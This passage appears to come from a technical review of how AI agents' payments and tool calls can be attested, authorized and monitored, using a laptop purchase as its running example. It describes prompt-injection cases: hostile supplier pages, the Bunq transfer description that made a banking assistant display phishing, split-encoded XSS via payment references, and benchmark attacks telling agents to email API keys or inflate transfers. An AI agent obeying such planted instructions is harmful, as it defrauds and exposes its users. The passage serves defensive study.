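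Even when a server passes this check, the agent can call only the tools on an allowlist that its operator keeps for that server. The software blocks calls to any other tool before a request leaves the machine. If the buyer's company allowed `create_payment` but not `change_bank_details`, an injected instruction could not make the agent call `change_bank_details` on that server. When a server fails the check, the software gives a warning in open mode and refuses the connection in "enclaved" mode.

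Metere had a language model try to get around both checks. The software blocked all 27,025 distinct tool names and all 14,378 forged clearances. Metere acknowledges that these results were almost guaranteed, because a name had to match the allowlist exactly and the model had no signing key. A more useful set of attacks revealed that an earlier version accepted a genuine clearance from the wrong host.

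An admitted server can still misbehave within its allowed tools or change what a tool does after admission. If the payment server changed the unit of `amount` from cents to euros, the tool's name would still match the allowlist and the agent would pay a hundred times too much. A clearance also has no expiry date of its own. Google's Gmail server publishes no clearance, so in the case that started the project, a locally signed connector takes its place and skips the check.

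The Confidential Computing Summit slides call Metere's work "attestable-mcp-server" and place it inside a hardware-protected payment system. But Metere's component is called mcp-attested, and it uses ordinary signatures. The term "enclaved" refers to a strict software setting, not a hardware enclave.

Another open-source project, *attestable mcp server*, does use hardware. It runs an MCP server in an Intel SGX enclave and puts the chip's signed report in the server's TLS certificate. The client compares the code measurement in the report with that of a public build that anyone can reproduce. The main agent could use this to check which program is about to receive its payment. However, the server sends this evidence during the TLS handshake, an approach that Sardar and colleagues found vulnerable to relay attacks.

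cMCP, the open-source gateway that Siddique describes, covers the agent's side of the call. The agent sends its calls through a gateway in a TEE, which applies a policy and signs a record of which tools ran and how the policy decided each call. By default, it signs one record per session, though an operator can choose one per call. Attesting the tool server and its response is still planned work.

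### Tools that an attested agent gains later

The same gap affects the agent's own attestation. A TEE measures the main agent's program, but that program fetches its list of tools from servers while it runs. If a server adds a tool that exports the company's supplier contracts, the agent can use it immediately. The program's hash, the agent's key and its certificate all stay the same, so a service that checks them won't detect the new tool.

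Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, calls this silent capability escalation and proposes putting a hash of the tool list in the agent's certificate. For $n$ tools:

$$h_{\text{cert}} = H\big(\{(\text{name}_i,\ \text{version}_i,\ h_i,\ P_i)\}_{i=1}^{n}\big)$$

Here $h_i$ is a hash of tool $i$'s code and $P_i$ is its permissions. When the agent asks for access at time $t$, the service hashes the agent's current list and refuses unless $h(t) = h_{\text{cert}}$. Adding a tool or changing a tool's code therefore requires a new certificate, which the agent can't issue to itself. New conversations and memories do not affect the hash.

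The check is fast, taking about 0.05 milliseconds to hash 100 tools and about 0.1 milliseconds to verify the certificates. An agent can also prove that its list is valid without revealing all of it, but verification then takes about 14 milliseconds.

Capability binding has two weaknesses. For a closed tool, $h_i$ covers only the public description, so the payment server's operator could rewrite the function behind `create_payment` without changing the hash. The agent also reports its own current tool list, so a compromised agent could presumably report the old one. Measured code in a TEE could report the list more reliably, so capability binding and hardware attestation work better together than alone.

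Frequent updates are a smaller problem. Zhou estimates about 520 certificate operations a year for an agent whose ten tools change weekly, and suggests approving a range of versions to reduce that number. But a supplier could then change a tool without anyone reviewing the change, as long as the new version was within the approved range.

Zhou also wants to verify which model produced the agent's output. One option is replay, in which a verifier runs the declared model again on the recorded input and compares the two outputs. This costs at least one extra run of the model for each output it checks. If $n$ random checks all pass, the largest share $\epsilon$ of similar prompts on which a substitute model would fail is:

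$$\epsilon \le 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

where $1 - \alpha$ is the confidence level. After 100 successful checks, the bound is 4.5% at 99% confidence. A model altered to favor one supplier could stay within that share.

Replay also works only if the model gives the same answer each time it gets the same prompt. Zhou ran nine models repeatedly on the same prompts at their least random setting. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers matched in 98.7% of character positions on average, but Kimi K2.5's matched in only 16.9%, not far above the 11.4% for answers from different models. For a model like Kimi K2.5, a failed match is weak evidence that someone replaced the model.

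A zero-knowledge proof of the whole computation avoids replay. BAID, an earlier research system that Zhou uses for comparison, takes about 120 seconds to produce such a proof for a model with 7 billion parameters and about 10 milliseconds to verify it. If an agent made thirty model calls to buy the laptops, proving them one after another would take about an hour. Zhou's proof takes 0.17 to 0.75 seconds because it covers only the comparison of two outputs. It hides the outputs from the verifier but does not show that the declared model produced the second one.

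### Known code, an unaltered call and a true result

Even the two-minute proof covers only the model, not the tool. When a tool server returns an answer, the agent may want to establish three separate things: that the server runs known code, that nobody altered the call or the reply, and that the reply is true.

Suppose the price-comparison agent uses a price server that runs approved code in a TEE. The agent verifies the server's hardware evidence and ties that evidence to its connection with the server. The agent then asks for the price of a laptop, and the server reads a supplier's price feed and returns 899 euros. The supplier actually charges 1,249 euros, but someone there entered the wrong figure in the feed, perhaps deliberately.

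The server ran the right code, and both the question and the answer arrived intact. The main agent expects to pay 35,960 euros for 40 laptops and chooses this supplier over cheaper ones. The invoice is for 49,960 euros, which is still within the buyer's limit.

Attesting the supplier's database as well would not solve the problem, because the database could work correctly and still contain the wrong price. Zhou similarly concludes that if nobody can verify one agent's output, the next agent in the chain can at best prove "the correct computation on *incorrect* input".

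Forough and colleagues list provenance among their security goals for agents, meaning a record of where a result came from and which attested components influenced it. For the laptop, this record would trace the 899 euros to the supplier's feed, which would help the buyer complain to the right company, but only after the purchase.

A signed offer would be more useful. The supplier could sign the product code, quantity, price and expiry date, and the payment server could refuse an invoice above that price. The signature lets the buyer hold the supplier to the price, though it doesn't make the price correct. This works because the supplier can decide to honor a price. It wouldn't work the same way for a claim that a refurbished battery will last three years, because no one can make that true by deciding to.

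A second source can also expose an error if it is independent. Two attested price servers that read the same feed would both return 899 euros.

### Binding the call and its effect to both ends

For the call itself, both ends could sign. Let $n$ be a unique number, $d$ the tool's description and $r$ the result:

$$c = H(\text{server's key},\ d,\ \text{arguments},\ n), \qquad \text{agent signs } c, \qquad \text{server signs } (c,\ H(r))$$

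If both keys belong to attested TEEs, an outsider can verify which program made the request and which one answered it. Including the server's key prevents anyone from reusing the request with another server. Including $d$ exposes a change from cents to euros in the tool description, because the hash would no longer match the description the agent read.

The systems above each provide part of this:

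| System | Evidence about the server's code | Evidence about the call | Evidence about the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttestMCP | None; a certificate lists its capabilities | An HMAC | An HMAC |
| mcp-attested | None; a signer vouches for the server | The tool's name must be on an allowlist | None |
| *attestable mcp server* | A hardware measurement | An attested TLS connection | An attested TLS connection |
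| cMCP | Planned | A record signed in the agent's gateway | Planned |
| Zhou's framework | A hash of the code, or of the description if the tool is closed | Both ends sign a hash | Both ends sign a hash |

An HMAC proves little to an auditor, since anyone with the shared key could have written the message, and a TLS connection leaves no lasting proof. Zhou's records come closest to the scheme above, though they don't require the signing keys to be in a TEE.

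None of these systems attests to the real-world effect of a tool call. The payment server can sign a result that reads "paid", but the signature shows only what the server's code reported. The bank would have to sign a statement containing $c$ to confirm that the money moved, and banks have no standard way to do that for an agent's tool call. Even with such a statement, the bank might later reverse the transfer.

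The July release makes it harder to match a call to one effect. After a broken connection, even a retry of the same call must carry a new ID, so the payment server might pay twice unless the arguments contain a purchase number that the server checks before paying. A call can also take several requests if the server requires more input partway through, and the final receipt would have to cover all of them.

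## Binding an agent's actions to what its principal wanted

Even a complete set of receipts for the laptop purchase would show only that the main agent ordered 40 machines and the bank moved the money, not whether the buyer wanted them. Several groups are trying to narrow this gap by having the buyer sign a statement of intent before the agent acts. People use "intent" to mean three different things, and how far this approach can work depends on which one they mean.

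### Three meanings of intent

| Meaning | In the laptop purchase | Who can sign it |
|---|---|---|
| The principal's instruction | "Buy 40 laptops from approved suppliers for at most 50,000 euros" | The buyer |
| The agent's declared purpose | The operator's system prompt, or a message from the agent that it is ordering what the buyer asked for | The operator or the agent |
| The actual cause of the agent's output | Whatever led the model to choose this supplier | Nobody, at present |

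An instruction and a declared purpose are data, so software can hash and sign them, but a signed purpose can still be false. For example, an agent that has followed a hidden instruction on a supplier's page may mistakenly report that it is following the buyer's instructions.

The actual cause of an agent's action arises while the model runs, from the weights and everything the model has read, so it can't be hashed like a file. A TEE can measure the weights and record a hash of the input, as Omega does, but those hashes don't show which part of the input led to the action. Asking the agent to explain its choice doesn't solve this, because the explanation is another output of the same model.

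*AI Identity* lists verifying intent among five critical gaps that no current technology closes. It argues that today's credentials authenticate an agent's "container", such as its token or certificate, but don't show why the agent makes its next tool call. The same model can also respond differently to the same input, so even a credential that identified the agent perfectly couldn't guarantee what it would do.

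### Google's signed mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and that every agent is a potential attacker. The protocol therefore has other parties check a purchase against conditions that the buyer signed, and does not try to establish why the agent chose it.

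FARIGATE, which makes a gateway for checking agent payments, notes that early descriptions of AP2 had separate intent, cart and payment mandates. Version 0.2 has two. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while the payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle it. Each mandate can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, authorizing one particular purchase.

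AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the buyer to approve mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary code with no language model involved. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, releases the means of payment. If the payment server plays that role, the laptop purchase needs these mandates:

| Mandate | Signer | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | The buyer, through the trusted surface | Approved suppliers, acceptable product numbers, a quantity of 40, the main agent's public key |
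| Open payment | The buyer, through the trusted surface | A maximum of 50,000 euros, allowed payees, a hash of the open checkout mandate, the main agent's public key |
| Closed checkout | The main agent | The supplier's signed order (`checkout_jwt`) and its hash (`checkout_hash`) |
| Closed payment | The main agent | The same hash (`transaction_id`), the `payee`, the `payment_amount` and the `payment_instrument` |

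When the buyer is away, the parties sign in this order:

1. The main agent drafts both open mandates. The trusted surface displays them, confirms the buyer's identity, for example with a fingerprint, and signs them.
2. The main agent assembles an order, and the supplier signs it: 40 laptops at 1,249 euros each.
3. The main agent signs both closed mandates with its own key and adds a hash that ties each one to its open mandate.
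4. The payment server checks the payment mandates and returns a payment token for this purchase.
5. The supplier receives the token and the checkout mandates, compares the order with the buyer's conditions, and starts the payment.
6. The supplier's payment processor confirms that the payment belongs to this order and signs a payment receipt. The supplier signs a checkout receipt.

If the buyer is present, the supplier signs the order first, and then the buyer signs the closed mandates directly. In UCP, a related protocol for the rest of the shopping process, the signature on the checkout mandate also covers the supplier's signature, which ties the approval to the exact terms the supplier offered.

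A thief who steals a closed payment mandate can't use it for a different order, because the hash wouldn't match. A stolen open mandate is useless without the main agent's private key. A verifier must treat any condition it doesn't recognize as failed.

The buyer's signature may be weaker evidence of consent than it sounds. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lets the buyer sign with a credential from an outside issuer, but it also lets the company that provides the agent sign after obtaining the buyer's consent. In the second case, the supplier has only that company's word that the buyer agreed. The sample open mandates in the documentation carry a signing key labeled `agent-provider-key-1`.

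The agent also drafts the mandate. AP2's condition for goods matches product numbers, so somebody has to turn "40 laptops" into a list of acceptable models. The list helps if the buyer approves only new models, because refurbished machines with their own product number would fail the check. But if the agent reads a hostile supplier page before it drafts the list, the refurbished model could be on the list that the buyer signs. The trusted surface would display the list accurately, but the buyer would have to notice the refurbished model before signing.

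Signatures alone don't prevent the agent from using one open mandate for two orders. AP2 relies first on ordinary code on the agent's side, which must not approve a second order until it has a receipt rejecting the first. Payment companies may also refuse overlapping orders, but they don't have to. Hardware attestation could help by showing that approved code controls the agent's signing key, but version 0.2 of AP2 doesn't require it. That version also leaves delegation between agents out of scope, so the main agent has no standard way to hand its mandate to the ordering agent.

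The documentation defines the limit on a payment in cents, but one of its examples sets a maximum of 100.50, so an agent and a payment server could interpret the same limit in different units. If the agent wrote a buyer's limit of 50,000 euros as 50,000 and the server read it as cents, the server would refuse anything above 500 euros. If the agent correctly wrote the limit as 5,000,000 cents and the server read it as euros, the server would allow a payment of 5 million euros.

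### Visa, Mastercard and the FIDO Alliance

According to the Confidential Computing Summit slides, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol puts a signed agent identity in the headers of every request, so a merchant can check which agent is calling each time rather than once per session. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives agents tokenized identities and issues changing credentials tied to what the cardholder authorized. By these descriptions, Visa's signature mainly identifies the agent, while Mastercard's credential is also tied to the permitted purchase. Of the three, AP2 specifies the purchase terms in the most detail.

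The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, chartered a working group on authentication for agents on 27 and 28 April 2026. The group has three workstreams: verifiable user instructions, agent authentication, and trusted delegation for commerce. These cover the principal's instructions and the agent's identity and authority, but not what actually caused the agent's output. Google has contributed AP2 to the Alliance, where work on the specification will continue.

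The slides criticize all these schemes for not specifying a hardware root of trust. This criticism is fair for the keys and the code that uses them. AP2's designers mention hardware-attested user keys as a possible future way to establish trust in a mandate. But keeping a key in hardware doesn't prevent it from being used to sign a purchase the user didn't want.

### An overpriced purchase that passes every check

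Suppose the buyer signs an open mandate for 40 laptops of one model, from any of three approved suppliers, for at most 50,000 euros. The main agent orders them at 1,249 euros each, or 49,960 euros in total. Another approved supplier was offering the same laptops at 900 euros each, or 36,000 euros in total.

The buyer has paid 13,960 euros too much, even though the supplier, model, quantity and total all satisfy the mandate. The signatures are also valid, and the attestation evidence matches the approved software.

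A hidden instruction may have steered the agent, the price-comparison agent may have missed the cheaper offer, or the model may have preferred the first acceptable result. The agent may also have chosen well, if the cheaper supplier needed six weeks to deliver and the buyer had mentioned that the laptops were urgent. The mandates and signatures would be the same in every case.

*Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study that attacked AP2 through prompt injection, warns that such attacks can bias which product an agent selects. AP2's designers list this threat as "manipulated discovery" and answer that the buyer's conditions bound the worst case. They do, and the bound is easy to calculate. If $B$ is the signed limit, $q$ the quantity and $p$ the best available price:

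$$\text{largest overpayment} = B - qp = 50{,}000 - 40 \times 900 = 14{,}000 \text{ euros}$$

A limit of 40,000 euros would have cut the largest overpayment to 4,000 euros. It would also have blocked the purchase if the cheap offer had sold out and the next best price had been 1,050 euros. A buyer who knew the right price in advance could set a tight limit, but finding that price was part of the agent's job.

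Another option is a condition on the outcome, such as "the lowest price among approved suppliers". AP2 allows new types of condition if their designer specifies how to evaluate them. To evaluate this one, the payment server would need the other offers. Since the list of approved suppliers is short, the server could require a signed quote from each and refuse any order that wasn't the cheapest. It would not need the agent's reason for choosing the expensive supplier. This would work for identical machines and suppliers that reply promptly, but a rule for "good value" is harder to write when models, warranties and delivery dates differ.

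### Delegation receipts

AP2 checks an agent's purchase against the buyer's conditions, but the company that operates the agent writes its system prompt and can change it after the buyer has agreed. Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, proposes a receipt that makes such changes detectable. It combines the buyer's permissions with the operator's declared purpose, under the buyer's signature:

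| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `scope` | Permitted reads, writes, deletions and program executions |
| `boundaries` | Prohibitions that the operator can't override |
| `timeWindow` | When the permission starts and ends |
| `operatorInstructions`, `instructionHash` | The operator's stated instructions and their hash |
| `signerPublicKey`, `signature` | The buyer's public key and signature |
| `delegationId` | A hash of the receipt's contents |

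The operator first shows the buyer its instructions and the proposed limits. The buyer reviews and signs them, preferably with a key that never leaves secure hardware. The receipt then goes into an append-only log, which returns a timestamp. The agent must not start until the log confirms the entry.

Before each action, the agent checks that the buyer hasn't revoked the receipt, that the signature and time are valid, and that the action is within the receipt's scope and boundaries. It also hashes the operator's current instructions and compares the result with the hash in the receipt. If the operator had added "prefer suppliers that pay us a commission", or even corrected a typo, the hashes would differ and the agent would have to stop and alert the buyer. A hidden line on a supplier's page wouldn't change the hash, because it isn't part of the operator's instructions.

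The agent performs these checks on itself, so a compromised agent could skip them. Nelson therefore wants a TEE to attest to the agent's software, and wants the operating system to block forbidden actions.

The receipt would be a poor place for the buyer's terms. Nelson bans natural language from the scope because software can't check it reliably, and requires pairs such as "payments:create" instead. Those pairs have no obvious place for a quantity or a price. The boundaries field could hold "no payment above 50,000 euros", but the draft doesn't define how software should interpret such a string. Nelson acknowledges a "semantic gap" between the scope a person authorizes and what they intend.

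Nelson proposes narrowing the gap by running the agent in a simulation first. The software supplies mock data, records every operation the agent attempts, and uses that record to propose a scope for someone to review. This should prevent a buyer from granting needless access to email or files. But a test with harmless supplier pages wouldn't show how the agent reacts to a hostile one. Nelson's draft also has a guided mode that approves the proposed scope automatically, and a receipt produced that way documents what the agent tends to do more than what the buyer wants.

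When the agent needs an operation outside its scope, it can pause and ask the buyer for a "micro-receipt" covering that one action. Nelson warns that a malicious operator could send so many of these requests that the buyer stops reading them, and recommends a minimum interval between requests. Buyers may still stop reading less frequent requests, so it makes sense to reserve approvals for actions with serious consequences.

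### Approval at the moment of action

R10, the last of Reece's ten requirements, covers such actions. The buyer's company might require a person to approve every payment above 10,000 euros. Under R10, this rule stays attached to the delegated authority. Agents further down the chain may make it stricter but can't remove it, and a payment server that can't interpret the rule must refuse the payment.

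The approver must be a person distinct from the agent that carries out the action. For the laptops, the approval could work like this:

1. The ordering agent proposes a payment of 49,960 euros to a named supplier for 40 laptops, on behalf of the buyer.
2. The approver reviews this proposal and signs it.
3. The agent sends the payment request together with the signed approval.
4. The payment server compares the amount, the payee and every other argument with the approval. It also checks the approver's authority against information it already holds, without contacting the buyer's company.
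5. If everything matches, the server marks the approval as used and admits the payment in one indivisible step.

An approval for 49,960 euros doesn't cover a payment of 49,961. The server must refuse the altered request without using up the approval. Otherwise, an attacker could use up each approval by sending a slightly wrong request, and the approver would have to approve the payment again each time. In the server's records, this attack would look like a security check working correctly.

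Exact matching also requires both sides to represent the action the same way. The approver may see "49,960.00 EUR" while the payment server receives 4,996,000 cents. Reece requires a declared rule for converting one into the other, and treats a missing or ambiguous rule as a failed verification.

Limiting an approval to a single use is harder when the payment company runs several copies of its server, because two copies could accept the same approval at once. The copies need a shared record of used approvals, and any copy that can't reach it must refuse the payment. The agent also can't reuse an approval after a timeout, because the first payment may have gone through. Someone has to find out whether it did before anyone tries again.

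Two projects, EMILIA and OASNT, have implemented much of R10. Their developers report that both tie each approval to an exact action and accept it only once. Neither fully carries the approval rule through the delegation chain. EMILIA meets that part of the requirement only conditionally, and OASNT keeps the rule in the receiving service's policy. An agent can't remove the rule from that service, but it might find another payment provider that doesn't have it.

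R10 also doesn't establish that the approver understood what they signed. Reece separates three facts that a system might establish. The approval can prove which text the signature covers. Proving that a screen displayed that text requires separate evidence, and the draft leaves this open. A signature can't prove that the approver read and understood the text. OASNT includes a hash of the exact bytes shown to the approver, which helps establish what was displayed but not whether the approver understood it.

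For the overpriced laptops, the screen could correctly show the supplier, the model, 40 units, 1,249 euros each, and a total of 49,960 euros. The approver sees an approved supplier and a total below the limit, but not the offer at 900 euros, and signs. The software could add a price comparison, but if the figures came from the price-comparison agent, they would repeat its mistake.

The approver could instead spend a few minutes checking the other suppliers' websites. That is reasonable for an order of this size, but it would defeat the purpose of using an agent to make dozens of small purchases a day.

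All of this assumes that the agent can't approve its own request. If it runs with the buyer's credentials, it may be able to sign the approval itself, and checking the signature later couldn't reveal that. The approval key has to be somewhere the agent can't use it, such as on the approver's phone.

### The two-cent transfer at Bunq

The bank transfer attack in the summit slides comes from a test at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe how they tested the assistant in the bank's app. They work for Blue41, which sells monitoring for AI agents.

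Their article is dated 29 April. The summit slides date the attack to 10 June, the day tvissers (2026) posted the article to the forum Hacker News under the title *A €0.01 bank transfer could compromise a banking AI agent*. According to the description of the test, the amount was two cents, not one.

The tester sent the money to a customer's account with hostile instructions in the transfer's description. When the customer asked the assistant for recent transactions, the assistant retrieved the description with the other data and followed the instructions. It displayed a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again. Such a message could include real transaction details, and it appeared inside the bank's own app.

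The assistant had filters against prompt injection, but the text resembled ordinary transaction data closely enough to get past them. Blue41, whose article no longer names the bank, reports that it discussed several remedies with the bank, including giving the assistant fewer fields written by outsiders, separating data from instructions, restricting links and monitoring the assistant's behavior. The two companies then confirmed that the bank's fixes worked against the vulnerability.

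Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* describes a similar attack that used two one-cent transfers to target a banking assistant. The bank's payment references couldn't contain the angle brackets needed for web code, so the attacker encoded them, split the code between the two references, and told the assistant to combine and decode the parts. A filter that checked each reference separately would have processed only a fragment of the code at a time.

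The summit slides claim that an attested context path makes this attack "impossible". Blue41's account makes it possible to test the claim step by step:

| Step | What attestation could confirm | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker sends two cents with a hostile description | The bank's approved software recorded a real transfer | None |
| The assistant retrieves the description | Approved code received the text unaltered | None; the instructions arrive intact |
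| The model follows the instructions | The approved model and system prompt were running | None; no measured component changed |
| The assistant displays the phishing message | The message came from the bank's real assistant | None; this might even make the message more convincing |

According to the talk's appendix, attestation doesn't stop prompt injection. The appendix recommends a fixed policy, but that policy would need to cover more than payments. A limit on the amount or payee wouldn't have helped at Bunq, because the assistant never tried to move money, and the harm was in the message it displayed. A rule against links to outside websites might have blocked the phishing page. Attestation could then give an outside party evidence that the approved version of the rule was running.

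An attested path could also label the payment description as text from an outsider, so that ordinary code could remove it before the model read it. Blue41 recommends leaving out any field the task doesn't require. But customers often recognize a payment by its description, so an assistant that lists recent transactions may well need to show it.

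## Attesting policies and behavior

Evidence that a rule was running doesn't show that the rule governed everything the agent did. A bank could load a rule against outside links and still let its assistant send messages by a route that bypasses the rule. Anyone relying on the rule also needs to know about the agent's behavior, but ordinary attestation measures only code.

### Properties instead of hashes

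Haldar, Chandra and Franz raised this problem in *Semantic Remote Attestation* (2004). They pointed out that attestation certifies which program is running, but the other party wants to know whether the program obeys a security policy, and has to take the vendor's word for that. They also expected lists of approved hashes to become unmanageable because users install patches in different combinations. Ten optional patches are enough to produce about a thousand versions of one program.

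Their solution was a trusted virtual machine, meaning a language runtime like Java's, not a rented cloud machine. It runs the program and checks or enforces properties for a remote party. They tried this on a simple file-sharing network, where computers tell each other which files they hold. The remote party sent a small program that the virtual machine ran on every outgoing message to check that the sender had given its own network address and that any file it offered existed. Exchanging 5,000 messages took about 10 seconds with or without the checks.

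Sadeghi and Stüble made the other 2004 proposal, property-based attestation, in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*. *Property-based Remote Attestation* (Bechtold, 2005) explains that this method translates the properties a remote party demands into concrete machine configurations, and back. The remote party learns that the machine has the property without learning its detailed configuration, but somebody still has to decide which configurations have which properties.

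Both proposals still used hashes. Haldar and colleagues needed an ordinary hash to attest the virtual machine itself. But a verifier needs the hash of only one checker, instead of the hashes of all the programs that the checker examines. Several recent systems for agents use the same idea.

*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) revives it for software whose source code is secret. An audit program runs inside a TEE, examines the code, and produces a signed report that ties the code's hash to the results. A second program, also in a TEE, builds the software and produces a report that ties the same source hash to the finished version. A customer can use the two reports to confirm, without seeing the code, that the running software was built from code with those audit results. Imamura's prototype ran Bandit, a security scanner for Python, inside Intel SGX.

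The developer of the price-comparison agent could use this to prove that the agent's code passed a scan without revealing the code. However, a developer can run many audits and disclose only the favorable ones, so Imamura advises relying parties to specify which audits they require. The buyer also couldn't learn from a clean code scan which laptops the agent's model tends to recommend.

### Loaded, enforced and right

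Suppose the main agent's policy allows payments only to approved suppliers and only up to 50,000 euros. A payment server could hear three different claims about that policy:

| Claim | What could support it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The machine loaded the policy | A hash of the policy in a signed hardware report | The agent has a way to act without consulting it |
| Every action passed through the policy | Measured code that controls all of the agent's routes to the outside | The policy permits a harmful action |
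| It was the right policy | Human review and testing | The reviewers missed a case |

The easiest claim to prove is that a particular policy was loaded. Imamura describes how this works for confidential containers, which run inside a confidential VM. When the VM starts, the host places a hash of the policy in a field of the AMD or Intel attestation report. The policy engine inside the VM compares the policy it receives with that hash and starts the container only if they match. The cloud operator could supply a different policy, but then the hash in the report would not match the one the verifier expects. The verifier also has to check the engine's measurement, because a modified engine could load the right policy and ignore it.

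To show that every action passed through the policy, a system needs complete mediation. Zhou and Zhang note that this is difficult with agents because one action may affect several tools, other agents and outside services. Some systems check actions against the policy at a point the agent's traffic must cross. For example, ceLLMate intercepts a browser's web requests, and AgentBound confines the processes that run MCP servers.

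Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a condition on effects:

$$\alpha(\mathcal{E}(M(P))) \subseteq [\![P]\!]$$

$P$ is the policy, and $M(P)$ is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. $\mathcal{E}$ gives the effects those controls allow, $\alpha$ translates these effects into the policy's terms, and $[\![P]\!]$ is everything the policy permits. If the main agent can also order through a browser that is still logged in to a supplier's website, the left side includes purchases that the right side doesn't, so the condition fails. The condition can hold for a policy the buyer would not have wanted, and Zhou and Zhang treat writing the correct policy as a separate obligation.

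### Proving that a guardrail ran

A guardrail is a program that screens an agent's inputs, responses or tool calls. People who use someone else's agent can't tell whether the advertised guardrail is switched on, and the developer may not want to reveal the agent's prompts to prove it. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, get around this by measuring the guardrail and leaving the agent private:

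1. A TEE loads and measures an open-source wrapper program that contains the guardrail.
2. The wrapper loads the developer's private agent, which the TEE doesn't measure.
3. For each request, the wrapper runs the agent and applies the guardrail.
4. The TEE signs a document containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the request and response.
5. The user calculates the expected measurement from the public code and compares it with the document. The user also checks the signature and the hash.

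They tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using GPT-5.1 as its model and an AWS Nitro enclave as the TEE. Verification detected a changed line of guardrail code in all 10 attempts, altered documents in all 100 attempts, and altered responses in all 100 attempts. These results mainly confirm that the implementation works, since any change should cause a hash or signature check to fail.

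The guardrails and the agent ran 25% to 38% slower inside the enclave. Jin and colleagues report an average of 34%, although the four slowdowns in their results average 30%. Signing took about 98 milliseconds and verification about 5. These delays are probably acceptable for a chatbot. The enclave's server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as the ordinary server, but the latter was a very small machine at about one cent an hour.

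The guardrails were much less reliable than the proof. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. A fact-checking guardrail did better, catching 81% of the false claims. Because the guardrail has to be public, a dishonest developer can test responses against it until harmful ones get through. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as proof of safety.

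The proof also has two gaps. In the experiments, Llama Guard ran behind an outside company's API, so nothing measured the model's weights. The private agent also runs in the same enclave as the guardrail, so it might bypass the check if a flaw in the wrapper let it execute commands there. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the private part of the agent to material that can't execute, such as prompts. This would strengthen the proof but exclude developers whose agents have private code.

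### Omega's policy engine

Omega, the system that hashes an agent's parts separately, keeps the policy check outside the agent's control. Its agents have no direct network access. To call a tool or another agent, an agent sends a message to the orchestrator, which runs at a higher privilege level. A policy engine there checks the message against the rules, then forwards it or returns an error.

A rule for the laptop purchase could look like this in Omega's policy language:

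```
allow_payment :-
    endpointIs("payment-server")
  ∧ functionIs("create_payment")
  ∧ isInList(argVal("payee"), approved_suppliers)
  ∧ le(argVal("amount"), 50000)
  ∧ le(numCalls("create_payment"), 1)
```

The agent may call `create_payment` on the payment server once, for at most 50,000 euros, to a payee on the list. Bodea and colleagues measured about 40 milliseconds per check, less than 2.5% of the time a typical model call takes.

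The engine checks messages to tools and other agents, but not the agent's calls to its language model. Bodea and colleagues reason that a bad plan does no harm until the agent acts on it. The engine also doesn't check the agent's answer to its user, so Omega's rules wouldn't have stopped the phishing message at Bunq.

To test the engine, Bodea and colleagues adapted the MCPSecBench benchmark and wrote five attacks. Each had 20 user prompts and a hostile instruction in the text that the model read. The tools were simulated and could report whether the agent had called them in a harmful way. These are the average success rates over 10 runs with GPT OSS 120B, an open-weight model:

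| Attack | Hostile instruction | Rule | Success without policy | Success with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | Email the user's API keys to an outsider | Only listed recipients | 99.5% | 0% |
| Repeated purchase | Buy a second guitar | At most one purchase | 90% | 0% |
| Forbidden file | Read a file that the agent's prompt puts off limits | Only listed files | 100% | 0% |
| Privilege escalation | Display the user's credentials | No rule allows the tool | 99.5% | 0% |
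| Altered transfer | Add 1,000 to the amount | Ask the user first | 100% | 0%, with user confirmation |

In the first four attacks, the engine can decide by comparing the call with a list or a count. The altered transfer is harder. The user asks the agent to send 125 dollars to a seller, and the hostile text tells it to add 1,000. A transfer of 1,125 dollars is a valid call, and the correct amount appears only in the user's sentence, which the engine doesn't interpret. The rule therefore makes the system ask the user for permission.

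The last 0% result therefore depends on the user noticing the change and refusing. The permission predicate, `userAllows("transfer")`, names the function but not the amount. If the on-screen question also omitted the amount, a user who had just requested a transfer would have good reason to say yes.

Omega lets the agent's provider leave blanks in a policy for the user to fill in. If the user entered 125 there as well as in the prompt, the engine could check the altered transfer against that amount and block it without asking the user. That works when the user knows the exact amount in advance, but the laptop buyer knows only the maximum.

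Stopping the harmful calls didn't fully restore the agent's usefulness, so an attacker who can't steal anything may still be able to keep the agent from doing its job. Without hostile text, GPT OSS 120B made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts. Hostile text reduced this to 71.2%, and the policy raised it to 81%, because the error messages let the model try again. For a smaller DeepSeek model, the rate fell from 76% to 18.3%, and the policy raised it only to 27.3%.

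The test is stronger evidence for the rules than for complete mediation, because the prototype ran without the privilege levels meant to keep agents away from the engine.

### AEGIS and behavioral attestation

Omega checks a call before it happens. Another approach is to record what the agent does and compare the record with declared limits. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) call this behavioral attestation in *Attestation is All You Need*. Their system, AEGIS, is for supercomputing clusters, where many researchers' agents share storage and machines. It is meant to detect agents that have valid credentials but are following an attacker's instructions.

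A monitor on each machine uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs inside the kernel, to record when an agent opens, reads or writes files, connects to a network address, sends data, or starts a program. Once a second, the monitor signs a bundle containing a log of these accesses, the volume of data and a hash of the agent's process state. It sends the bundle to a central verifier.

The verifier compares the bundle with a signed profile of the agent's permitted behavior. The profile can limit which files, network addresses and tools the agent uses, how long it runs, and how data flows between projects. The verifier also looks for links between agents, such as one agent writing a file that another soon reads. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the agent down, cuts it off from shared storage, suspends it, or terminates it and revokes its credentials.

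Li and colleagues ran four attacks on a real machine, three times each, and AEGIS detected all of them every time:

| Attack | What gave it away | Median data sent before detection |
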